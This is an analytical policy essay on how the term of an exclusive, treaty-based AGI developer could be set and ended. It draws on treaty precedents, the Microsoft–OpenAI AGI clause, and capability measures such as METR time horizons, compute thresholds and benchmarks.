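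Companies would share in the profits but have no votes. If they bought the whole 23%, 77 percentage points of equity would carry votes, and the United States would hold 52 of them, or 67.5%. That is just over two-thirds, so the United States could renew or end the right alone, whatever the default. It would lose this power if other countries bought just two of the 23 points, because its share would fall to 52 out of 79, or 65.8%. But the project would sell this equity in stages, so if unsold equity doesn't count, the United States would start with 67.5% of the votes and could amend the treaty alone until other countries had bought enough.

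It is also unclear whether the 10% for states in good standing would carry votes. If it didn't, and companies held the 23%, the American share of the votes would be 52 out of 67, or 77.6%.

The main text of Forethought's note also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions. With nine founders, that means six. Even with 67.5% of the votes, the United States would then need five other founders to pass any motion, though it could still block one alone. Any four founders together could also block a motion. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares, four of them would own 7.5% of the equity. By blocking a motion, those four could end the exclusive right under default-expire, or keep it going under default-continue, against the wishes of every other member.

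A founder that lost a vote might still be able to stop the work. Under Forethought's plan, the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt its models so that only six founders acting together could unlock them. A single founder could therefore shut down the data centres while the exclusive right continued in law, leaving nobody training the largest models.

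### The reverse veto

The UN Security Council can impose sanctions only if nine of its 15 members vote for them and none of Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States vetoes them. In 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council imposed sanctions on Iraq with no end date. Lifting them required another resolution, which any of those five countries could veto. The lawyer David Caron called this power the "reverse veto" in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993). By the late 1990s France and Russia wanted to ease the sanctions, but American and British opposition helped keep most of them in place until 2003, after the invasion of Iraq.

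Caron suggested that a resolution imposing sanctions could set an easier voting rule for ending them. Such a rule would need care in an AGI treaty with votes like those in Forethought's draft, because the United States would hold 52% and could decide alone if a simple majority were enough. If each founder instead had one vote and five votes were enough, no state could decide or block anything alone.

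The Council has often used end dates instead. These prevent the kind of reverse veto it faced over Iraq, but they let any permanent member block renewal. In August 2023, Russia vetoed a renewal of sanctions on Mali that 13 of the Council's 15 members supported, and the sanctions ended.

The UN's sanctions on North Korea have no end date, but the panel of experts that monitored them needed a new mandate every year. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, again against 13 votes in favor, so the panel closed while the sanctions stayed in force. An AGI treaty could have the same weakness if the exclusive right continued by default but members had to vote every year to keep the outside inspectors.

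### Bringing sanctions back on Iran

In 2015, the Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions on Iran in return for limits on the country's nuclear programme. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could have vetoed a new sanctions resolution. The Council therefore agreed on a procedure known as *snapback*, under which the sanctions would return 30 days after a party to the deal reported a serious breach, unless the Council voted to continue the relief. Any permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing that vote, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to prevent it. The relief therefore continued by default until a party reported a breach, and lapsed by default after that.

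Britain, France and Germany reported a breach on 28 August 2025. In September, a resolution to continue the relief received four votes, with nine against and two abstentions, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. Russia and China had voted for the resolution and had no other way to stop the sanctions in the Council. The vote only partly tested the procedure, because the resolution was five votes short of the nine it needed and would have failed even if no member had a veto. But if the Council had voted on imposing sanctions instead, either Russia or China could have blocked them.

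The power to restore the sanctions was due to expire on 18 October 2025, which helps explain why the three governments acted when they did. Russia, China and Iran called their report invalid and refused to recognise the sanctions. In 2020 most Council members had rejected an American attempt to use the same procedure, because the United States had left the nuclear deal two years earlier. Snapback removed the need for a vote to restore sanctions, but governments could still dispute whether it had been triggered properly.

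In an AGI treaty, a similar clause could let the exclusive right continue until a member reported a serious breach of the safety rules, then end it unless members voted to keep it. With the votes it has in Forethought's draft, the United States could end the right alone by reporting a breach and then blocking the vote to keep the right. Drafters could require independent inspectors to confirm the breach first, though members would then argue about who appointed the inspectors.

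### Which default is safer?

The argument for default-expire is that people who want to keep others out of a technology should have to justify it again from time to time. A powerful member then can't preserve its privilege just by blocking a vote. Default-expire works badly if members think a lapse would be disastrous. Four small founders could threaten to block renewal unless they received more chips or a larger share of the profits. If no member was willing to risk a lapse, they would all vote for renewal whether or not the exclusive right was still a good idea.

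The argument for letting the right continue by default is that a quarrel or a missed deadline shouldn't restart a dangerous race. Section 702 lapsed partly over an appointment, and an AGI treaty could lapse over a dispute unrelated to AI. But continuing by default doesn't protect the other members if the one that gains most from the monopoly can also block its end, as the United States could under Forethought's draft.

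These arguments assume that everyone may train large models once the exclusive right ends. But the ban on training and the holder's exemption from it could have different defaults. If members failed to agree on renewal, the exemption could lapse at once while the ban continued for another year. Nobody could then train the largest models, so the members that gained most from the project would have a strong reason to make concessions. Four small founders could still stop the project, but that wouldn't immediately restart the race. The arrangement would be much harder to accept if a country outside the treaty was close behind, because that country could overtake the members during the year.

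## How have time-limited international agreements ended?

If states set up an exclusive AGI developer by treaty, they would decide together what happened at the end of its term. States have often made agreements with end dates. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements concluded between 1925 and 2004 from the UN's treaty collection. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) reports that more than half of them had a limited duration. Her book *The Continent of International Law* puts the share at over 80% for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones.

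### Why states set end dates

Suppose two countries build a dam together, and each expects to gain $50 million a year. After ten years, one is gaining $90 million and the other only $10 million. If the agreement is permanent, the second country has a reason to break it, and might never have signed if it had foreseen the risk. If the agreement lasts ten years, the second country can put up with a bad deal until it expires, then ask for a better one.

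*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) turned this idea into a formal model in which states choose between a permanent agreement and a temporary one that they will renegotiate. Renegotiation takes time and money, so it is worthwhile only if the states start out unsure enough about who will gain what. It is also less useful if they learn little from experience. For example, if rainfall varies wildly from year to year, ten years may not show how much each country gains from a dam. In the model, states that have learned enough can make their next agreement permanent.

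In line with the main prediction, Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found that agreements in the sample were more likely to have end dates when states faced more uncertainty or were more averse to risk. One team judged how uncertain the situation was and another recorded the agreement's terms, which makes it less likely that coders inferred uncertainty from the presence of an end date.

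These figures cover only the terms states wrote into their agreements. When the end date arrived, states often signed another temporary agreement. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set export quotas to keep prices up. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow and wanted room to do so. An end date let both sides sign. Members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. The quota system eventually ended, which Koremenos regards as a success rather than a failure, because by then coffee prices had recovered and Latin American economies had diversified.

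### Intelsat's interim agreements

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, resembles MAGIC more than most international bodies do. It owned and ran a new technology, and its members had committed to a single worldwide system. They founded it under interim agreements.

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and wanted a global network, partly to gain influence in developing countries. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to build one with other countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the interim agreements the United States reached in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

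Votes depended on each country's expected use of the system, which members estimated from telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes. Its share would shrink as other countries joined, but the agreements limited the newcomers' votes so that the US share could never fall below 50.5%. The United States could therefore block any decision.

For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed another 12.5% of the votes on top of its own. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so it also needed some support from Europe. But if members still disagreed after 60 days about certain matters, such as the budget or a launch, the extra share required fell to 8.5%, and the United States could go ahead without any European votes. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. COMSAT managed the system.

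European governments had considered threatening to build a rival network, but they didn't have the technology. They accepted American control because the United States promised to negotiate "definitive" agreements later, when everyone expected its lead to be smaller. American negotiators saw this promise as a concession they had to make to get early control, and they tried to prolong the interim period as much as possible. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to become more powerful gives up an opportunity if it accepts terms that are hard to leave, which fits Europe's position.

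Intelsat's governing committee had to report on the options for permanent arrangements, and the United States had to convene talks on them. The new agreements had to keep the commitment to a single global system, protect existing investments, and let all parties help determine policy. They also had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies.

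The committee reported in December 1968, and the first conference opened in February 1969. Members needed two more conferences and a compromise proposal from Japan and Australia before they agreed on a text in May 1971. It took effect in February 1973, after two-thirds of them had signed.

| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Definitive agreements, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | Never above 40%, whatever its use of the system |
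| Management | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Possible, through a set procedure |

The duty to negotiate did not guarantee an agreement. Intelsat continued under the interim terms, which favoured the United States, until its members reached one. But the United States already had much of what it wanted. It had chosen the type of satellite, and the network had reached every continent by 1969. Forethought thinks the United States cared more about these early decisions than about control afterwards.

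Koremenos's model explains only part of this. In the model, states renegotiate because they have learned how an agreement works, and their bargaining power stays the same. In Intelsat's case, both sides expected Europe's bargaining power to grow.

The same promise might be worth less in an AGI treaty. If the leading country's advantage grew during the interim period, its partners would return to negotiations in a weaker position. Forethought acknowledges that a country expecting its dominance to grow may be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control.

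### How Intelsat lost its near-monopoly

Intelsat had hardly any competition in international satellite communications for more than a decade. The Soviet Union launched a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it remained small. Domestic satellite systems began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s, and regional ones, such as Eutelsat and Arabsat, in the 1980s. In the 1990s Intelsat lost telephone calls between fixed points to fibre-optic cables.

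Competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries. Its rules against price discrimination then required it to cut them in poor countries too, where it could otherwise have charged much more. Rich countries stopped supporting the organisation. After the Cold War, the United States also had less reason to win over poor countries with satellites. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Forethought covers these later years only briefly, so it is hard to say how much each cause contributed.

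Intelsat's near-monopoly had no expiry date. Its members weakened it in 1973 by allowing separate satellite systems, and their commitment to a single satellite system had never stopped anyone from laying cables. Developers who trained powerful models below MAGIC's compute threshold could similarly weaken MAGIC's position.

### What a permanent Non-Proliferation Treaty cost

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. In return, the five promised to help the others with civilian nuclear technology and to negotiate on disarmament.

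The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required a conference after 25 years, where a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The conference could not choose to end the treaty.

According to the Acronym Institute (1995), a disarmament research group, 175 of the 178 parties attended the conference in New York. Many developing countries were disappointed with progress on disarmament and, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*, feared that a permanent treaty would let the five recognised nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons forever without being held accountable. Before the conference, the two most likely results seemed to be a permanent extension by majority vote or a series of 25-year extensions by consensus.

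Supporters of a permanent treaty had a majority, but many of them worried that forcing a vote would damage the treaty's authority, particularly if the margin was small. This gave the other members bargaining power. Indonesia and South Africa proposed linking the extension to stronger reviews and a set of principles on disarmament. Members would still review the treaty every five years, but the new rules, which NTI's *1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference* reproduces, required them to look forward as well as back.

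Arab states, led by Egypt, wanted action on Israel's nuclear weapons. They got a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, though the Acronym Institute describes it as a watered-down version of what 14 of them had proposed. On 11 May 1995 the parties extended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely without a vote.

The five nuclear-weapon states gained more from this bargain. They got a permanent treaty, while the other states got political promises that the five could fail to keep without putting the extension at risk. The Middle East, for example, still has no zone free of nuclear weapons. If the treaty had been extended for another 25 years instead, the other states could have bargained again in 2020.

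Koremenos uses the NPT as evidence that states make agreements permanent once experience has reduced their uncertainty. Some early worries had faded, such as the fear that the treaty would hinder European integration. But the 1995 bargaining suggests that many members were still unhappy with how the treaty shared its benefits. They may have agreed to make it permanent because they were outnumbered and didn't want to weaken a treaty that also protected them from their neighbours.

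### Coal, warheads and battleships

In 1952, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg created the European Coal and Steel Community, which put their coal and steel industries under common rules for a 50-year term. Over the next few decades, they and other countries built what became the European Union, mostly through treaties with no end date. By the time the 50 years ended in July 2002, those treaties could cover coal and steel too, so the members let the original treaty expire, with little effect outside the two industries.

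New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that limited their long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. It took effect in 2011 with a ten-year term, which the two countries could extend once, by up to five years. They extended it in 2021, shortly before it was due to end. Finke notes that Russia later suspended its participation, accusing the United States of breaking the terms.

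When earlier limits ended, the two countries had signed new treaties. This time they had no successor ready, and they couldn't simply renew the old terms because they had already used their only extension. The cap on extensions prevented indefinite renewal, as intended, but it also removed the easiest way to keep the limits while they negotiated.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size and guns of warships belonging to the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Japan could have three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain could each have. The treaty was to last until at least the end of 1936 and continue after that until any member ended it for all five by giving two years' notice. Members didn't have to give a reason.

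Japan, which wanted naval equality with Britain and the United States, gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and the treaty ended two years later. Some members had already broken its limits or found ways around them. Because one member's notice ended the treaty for all five, the other four could not keep it going among themselves. By contrast, a single permanent member of the UN Security Council could keep the sanctions on Iraq in place by vetoing their removal.

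### What distinguished the outcomes

| Agreement | Original term | What happened if nobody acted? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat's interim agreements | Until members replaced them | They went on | Replacement, 1973 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years | Not stated | Indefinite extension, 1995 |
| Coal and Steel Community | 50 years | It ended | Expiry, 2002, with its work continuing under other treaties |
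| New START | 10 years, plus one extension | It ended | Expiry, 2026, with no successor |
| Washington Naval Treaty | About 14 years | It went on | Collapse, after Japan's notice |

New START could also count as a collapse, since Russia had stopped taking part three years before it ended. These five treaties are well known and ended in very different ways, so they can't show how often each outcome occurs. The coffee agreements, which members renegotiated several times with little public attention, may be more typical.

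The default explains some of the results but not the most important ones. Two of the treaties ended automatically on a set date, but whether the members had another arrangement ready mattered more. The Coal and Steel Community's expiry had little effect because Europe had put another arrangement in place decades earlier. The United States and Russia had none, so no limits remained when their treaty expired.

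It also mattered whether the powerful members still preferred an agreement to none. Intelsat's members argued for years about votes and management, but they all wanted a satellite network. Most NPT members wanted to keep that treaty, even if they disliked the terms of the extension. In both cases, dissatisfied members used the talks to ask for better terms. Japan decided that it would be better off without naval limits, and if the treaty had run longer, Japan would probably have broken it.

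An AGI treaty would face the same problem if a member with its own chips and researchers came to think it could win a race. The other members could offer it more votes or a larger share of the benefits, as Intelsat's members did for Europe. But this would work only if that member still preferred sharing control of AGI to trying to build it alone.

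## What happened to the AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI?

From 2019 until April 2026, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were due to end when OpenAI built AGI. The companies first changed the test for AGI, then changed who would decide whether it had been met. They eventually agreed to drop Microsoft's exclusivity and set end dates for most of what remained, although neither had announced that AGI had arrived.

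### A licence for "pre-AGI" technology

In July 2019 Microsoft (2019) announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI and an exclusive computing partnership. OpenAI needed the money for computing power. OpenAI said it would also raise money by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them, because the obvious alternative, building a product, would have meant changing its focus.

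The contract stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's 2018 charter, a public statement of its mission, has almost the same wording.

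That may be good enough for a mission, but the parties to a contract have to be able to apply it to a particular case. Suppose a system outperforms nearly all programmers, lawyers and accountants but can't cook, nurse or repair a roof. It might do most of the world's work measured by wages, but much less than half measured by hours. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), so it could choose between such readings.

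### The $100 billion test

In 2023, the companies reportedly agreed to define AGI more concretely, as a system that can generate at least $100 billion in profits (Maxwell (2024), *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of ‘AGI’*). That was roughly the most that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive. Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes the original press report at more length.

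The test therefore depended on whether OpenAI could pay its early investors in full, and had little to do with intelligence. Arditti's variable patent is similar, since it would last only until the inventor had earned enough. A system that did one thing well might pass the test if it was very profitable, while a much more general one might fail if competitors kept its price down.

The profit test was also less objective than it looks, because it relied on a forecast. According to the report Willison quotes, OpenAI's systems needed only "the ability to generate" the profits. An accountant could check profits already earned, but someone would have to estimate future sales, costs and competition for a system that might have been on the market for a week. It is unclear whether Microsoft had to accept OpenAI's estimate.

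### Bringing in a panel

By 2025 the companies disagreed about how close AGI was. According to a press report summarised by OODA Loop, people familiar with the matter said Altman and other OpenAI executives thought they could soon declare AGI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, doubted that AGI could be reached, and Microsoft wanted to remove the clause. Windows Central mentions claims that OpenAI planned to declare AGI early by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer.

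Much of this comes from unnamed sources, but OpenAI did have a motive. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) pointed out that the exclusivity clause would no longer bind OpenAI once it achieved AGI. Microsoft had invested $13 billion by then and based much of its market leadership on AI.

OpenAI also needed Microsoft's approval to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it didn't finish the conversion by the end of 2025. Microsoft won several concessions.

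The new terms, which OpenAI (2025) published on 28 October, left the declaration to OpenAI but required an independent panel of experts to verify it. They also gave Microsoft's rights different endings. If OpenAI had declared AGI in 2028 and the panel had verified it that year, the results would have been:

| Microsoft's right | If the panel verified AGI in 2028 | If it never verified AGI |
|---|---|---|
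| Exclusivity over OpenAI's models and products | Ends in 2028 | No separate end date, but the underlying licence ends in 2032 |
| Use of the models and products | Ends in 2032, and covers AGI too | Ends in 2032 |
| Access to confidential research methods | Ends in 2028 | Ends in 2030 |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Ends in 2028, with payments spread over a longer period | Goes on |

Only the research rights had both their own triggering event and their own latest end date. The licence to use the models no longer depended on AGI, so OpenAI had less to gain from declaring AGI early.

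Fortune called the panel a win for Microsoft. It at least protected Microsoft against a premature declaration of AGI, but OpenAI's announcement left out who would choose the experts, what evidence they would need and how long they could take. The panel also had nothing to verify unless OpenAI first declared AGI.

OpenAI might even have had a reason to delay declaring AGI. The same terms let Microsoft pursue AGI independently, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so, its models would be subject to a compute limit until OpenAI declared AGI. A declaration would have removed that limit on a competitor. The limit was far above the size of the leading models of 2025, so this was probably a minor consideration.

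### From exclusivity to dates

In February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and partners. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Amazon planned to invest $50 billion, and Microsoft hinted that it might dispute OpenAI's deal with Amazon's cloud business but took no legal action. In a joint statement that month, OpenAI and Microsoft said that Microsoft's exclusive licence remained and that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for judging whether it had been achieved had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). The companies didn't publish the definition, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was the 2019 wording, the profit test or something newer.

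Two months later they changed the contract again. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, it keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud company. It continues to pay Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

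These terms were still in force at the end of October, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). The whole history looks like this:

| Version | Who could pull the trigger? | What evidence was needed? | Who stood to gain? | What date stood behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract | OpenAI | A system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI | None announced |
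| 2023 agreement, as reported | OpenAI, perhaps with Microsoft's consent | The ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI | None reported |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, if the panel agreed | Not published | Mainly OpenAI | 2030 for research, 2032 for the licence, none for revenue |
| February 2026 | No change | No change, and still not published | No change | No change |
| April 2026 | Nobody, for the licence and payments | None | Both, in different ways | 2030 for payments, 2032 for the licence |

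Before October 2025, Microsoft's licence may have had an end date that the companies kept private. OpenAI described the licence as "extended" to 2032, which suggests an earlier end date.

The April announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, though he added "as far as I can tell", and Directions on Microsoft read it the same way. They are almost certainly right about the payments, which have to continue whatever OpenAI builds. But a small part of the clause may still apply, because the announcement doesn't cover the research rights, which in October 2025 were due to end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI.

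### Why did the trigger give way?

Microsoft gave simplicity, flexibility and certainty as reasons for the April changes, and said more predictable terms would help both companies build at scale. Neither company publicly blamed the AGI clause, so the case against it has to be based on how it worked.

The clause's definition of AGI was a problem throughout. The 2019 wording was close to what people mean by AGI but hard to apply. The profit test was easier to apply but didn't measure AGI. Finke describes this trade-off between accuracy and verifiability. Appointing a panel didn't solve the problem, because experts with no financial interest can still disagree about what "most economically valuable work" means.

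The clause left the declaration to OpenAI, which had an interest in the answer. OpenAI owned the technology and wanted to be free of the restrictions, so Microsoft feared that it would declare AGI too soon. MAGIC would have the opposite bias, toward waiting too long, if it had to judge when to let other developers in. The regional telephone companies also wanted to be freed from their restrictions, but they had to convince a judge or a regulator.

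The trigger also made the value of the contract hard to predict. Suppose OpenAI owed Microsoft $10 billion a year from the start of 2027. Under the October 2025 terms, ignoring their longer payment schedule, Microsoft would receive $20 billion if the panel verified AGI at the end of 2028 and $100 billion if it did so at the end of 2036. Under the April terms, Microsoft would receive $40 billion by the end of 2030 in either case, or less if the payments reached the cap. Investors in either company no longer have to guess when a panel will recognise AGI.

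In the example, OpenAI also gave up the chance to stop paying early, and Microsoft gave up any payments after 2030. If the reports about their leaders' views in 2025 are right, each company gave up the outcome it thought more likely, since Altman expected AGI soon and Nadella didn't. They may have changed their minds by April, but more likely the companies valued certainty or wanted other things in the deal, above all OpenAI's freedom to sell through Amazon and other cloud companies.

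According to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026), OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than either Xbox or search and advertising brought in. But Infobae notes that Microsoft didn't separate the revenue share from what OpenAI paid for cloud services, so this figure doesn't show how much money once depended on AGI. Press reports put the share at 20% of OpenAI's revenue, which neither company has confirmed. Microsoft also owned about 24% of OpenAI by then, so it indirectly bore roughly 24 cents of every dollar OpenAI paid it, which made the two companies' interests only partly opposed.

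Bargaining probably explains the timing of the changes better than any flaw in the clause does. The definition was just as vague in 2019, when AGI seemed remote and little money depended on it. Microsoft got its panel when OpenAI needed approval for its restructuring, and OpenAI got out of exclusivity soon after finding another large partner. British governments and the Bank of England often renegotiated early for similar reasons.

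### How far the case carries over

Microsoft and OpenAI could change their contract whenever both agreed, and they did so twice in six months. A treaty with many members would be much harder to amend. If its trigger turned out to be badly worded, the members might have to keep that wording for years or let the holder interpret it.

Microsoft's right was also commercial, giving it privileged access to one developer's technology while Google and other developers could compete with OpenAI throughout. MAGIC's exclusive right would ban everyone else from training large models. If OpenAI had declared AGI too early, Microsoft would have lost money and probably gone to court, but no ban on dangerous training would have ended. The companies could choose dates because they were predictable, since the dates didn't have to match the end of a danger.

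The panel's short life is weak evidence against expert panels. OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms after six months, and they had announced no declaration for the panel to verify. Nobody learned whether its members could have agreed on a verdict, or whether the companies would have accepted it.

Microsoft and OpenAI could easily trade the AGI trigger for something else. The 2019 licence covered pre-AGI technology. In October 2025, while OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval for its restructuring, it granted Microsoft rights to models developed after AGI as well, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Treaty members could bargain away a safety trigger in the same way, in return for chips or a larger share of the profits, if they could change it by the same vote as the treaty's other terms.

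## Should an AI developer's term be measured in years or in capability?

Microsoft and OpenAI replaced most of their AGI clause with dates, which are easy to check. But treaty members can't tell from a date how far AI will have advanced by then. The alternative is a *capability-indexed term*, whose length depends on what AI systems can do.

### How much progress fits into five years?

METR, a research organisation in California, tracks AI progress by the length of the software tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks and has AI models try the same ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% *time horizon* as the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon should complete about half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and a larger share of shorter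 ones.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. If a doubling takes *d* months, a five-year term covers 60/*d* doublings, and the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(60/*d*):

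| Doubling time | Doublings in five years | Growth | What a 12-hour horizon would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 15 | About 33,000-fold | About 200 working years |
| Seven months | 8.6 | About 380-fold | About 2.3 working years |

In the last column, a working year is 2,000 hours. The figures there start from METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

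These figures illustrate how quickly doublings compound and are not forecasts. Nobody could test the top row, because nobody can time a person on a 200-year task. A model that can do tasks 380 times as long also isn't 380 times as useful or dangerous. But a three-month difference in the doubling time changes the result 86-fold, so members who agreed on a five-year term might have very different ideas of what they had agreed to.

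Forecasts of advanced AI vary just as widely. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, cite independent experts whose median dates for automating AI research range from 2028 to 2033. In a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The survey's demanding definition of AGI explains some of the gap.

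A five-year term under an agreement signed in 2027 would end in 2032. If AGI arrived in 2029, the holder would have exclusive rights to it for three years. If AGI arrived in 2050, the exclusive right would have ended 18 years before the AGI it was meant to cover.

A term measured in capability would adjust to the pace of progress. A right that lasted until the best models' time horizon had doubled ten times would end after 40 months if each doubling took four months, and after 70 months if each took seven. Unlike a fixed term, a capability-based term would not penalize the developer for caution. But a sole developer would largely control the pace of progress at the frontier, so it could prolong its monopoly by working slowly even when safety didn't require it.

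### Compute thresholds go out of date

Training compute is easier to measure than capability, and most proposals for an exclusive developer rely on it. In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for everyone outside MAGIC. In 2026 Forethought suggested 10²⁷, a thousand times as much. The limits differ partly because the proposals have different aims, since a lower limit is more cautious but leaves less AI development to ordinary companies. AI had also advanced between the two proposals. By March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) placed 10²⁴ below the frontier, 10²⁵ at the frontier and 10²⁶ above it.

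If companies keep using more compute, a fixed limit will affect more and more of them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that 23 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold in the European Union's AI Act, by the end of 2024. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models, 81 of them above 10²⁶ FLOP. A limit that hardly anyone minded when the treaty was signed could have many opponents a few years later.

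Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. A common estimate is that the amount falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

If training efficiency triples every year, it grows 243-fold in five years. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would then allow models as capable as those that needed 2.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP when the treaty began. To keep the limit equally strict, members would have to cut it to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is roughly what Scher and colleagues estimate DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used for its R1 model. A treaty that at first restricted only enormous training runs would therefore end up banning runs of a size that companies had already completed by 2025.

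Members could write a yearly threefold cut in the compute limit into the treaty, but the true rate of progress is uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year. After two years, a fixed limit would allow nine times as much capability at the lowest estimate and 3,600 times as much at the highest. Progress is also uneven. According to Scher and colleagues, one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of ordinary progress. A scheduled cut would come too late for the next such invention, and if progress slowed, it would ban models that were no more dangerous than before.

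At some point a compute limit would stop working. If someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip, inspectors could not find every machine that could do it. An exclusive right based on compute would then end in practice, whatever date or condition the treaty contained. Scher and colleagues would try to prevent this by restricting research into better algorithms as well as large training runs, which is much more intrusive than restricting training runs alone.

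### Benchmarks run out

A treaty could measure capability directly, with a benchmark (a standard test for AI models). For example, the right might end when a model scored 90%. But models tend to master a benchmark soon after it appears. Researchers then write harder ones, and the new scores can't be compared with the old, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out.

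FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, stopped being useful for comparing strong models after 14 months. The best model solved about 5% of the problems when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch had also issued a corrected version in June 2026, because 42% of all FrontierMath problems contained errors. If a treaty had used the original test, members would have had to argue over whether to accept the corrections.

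METR's time horizon was partly an attempt to avoid this problem, because it puts easy and hard tasks on one scale. But it still needs tasks that the best models fail. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite METR was using by 2026, which left few tasks that could show the limit of its abilities. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's 12-hour estimate had a confidence interval of five to 66 hours.

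If a treaty had set its trigger at 24 hours, then on those figures Claude Opus 4.6 might already have passed it, or models might still have been nine months away, even with a doubling every four months. The two sides could have cited the same measurement, one to demand the end of the exclusive right and the other to ask for more tests.

METR can add harder tasks, but that changes the scale. When it introduced a new suite in January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error, which is reassuring for research, but in a treaty even a small revision could move the end date by months. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026)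 still describes such capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

The new tasks also show how much depends on the choice of test. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on mathematics or programming because a computer can check the answers. Judgement, such as choosing a good research question, is much harder to train this way. A trigger based on mathematics might therefore end the right years before one based on judgement.

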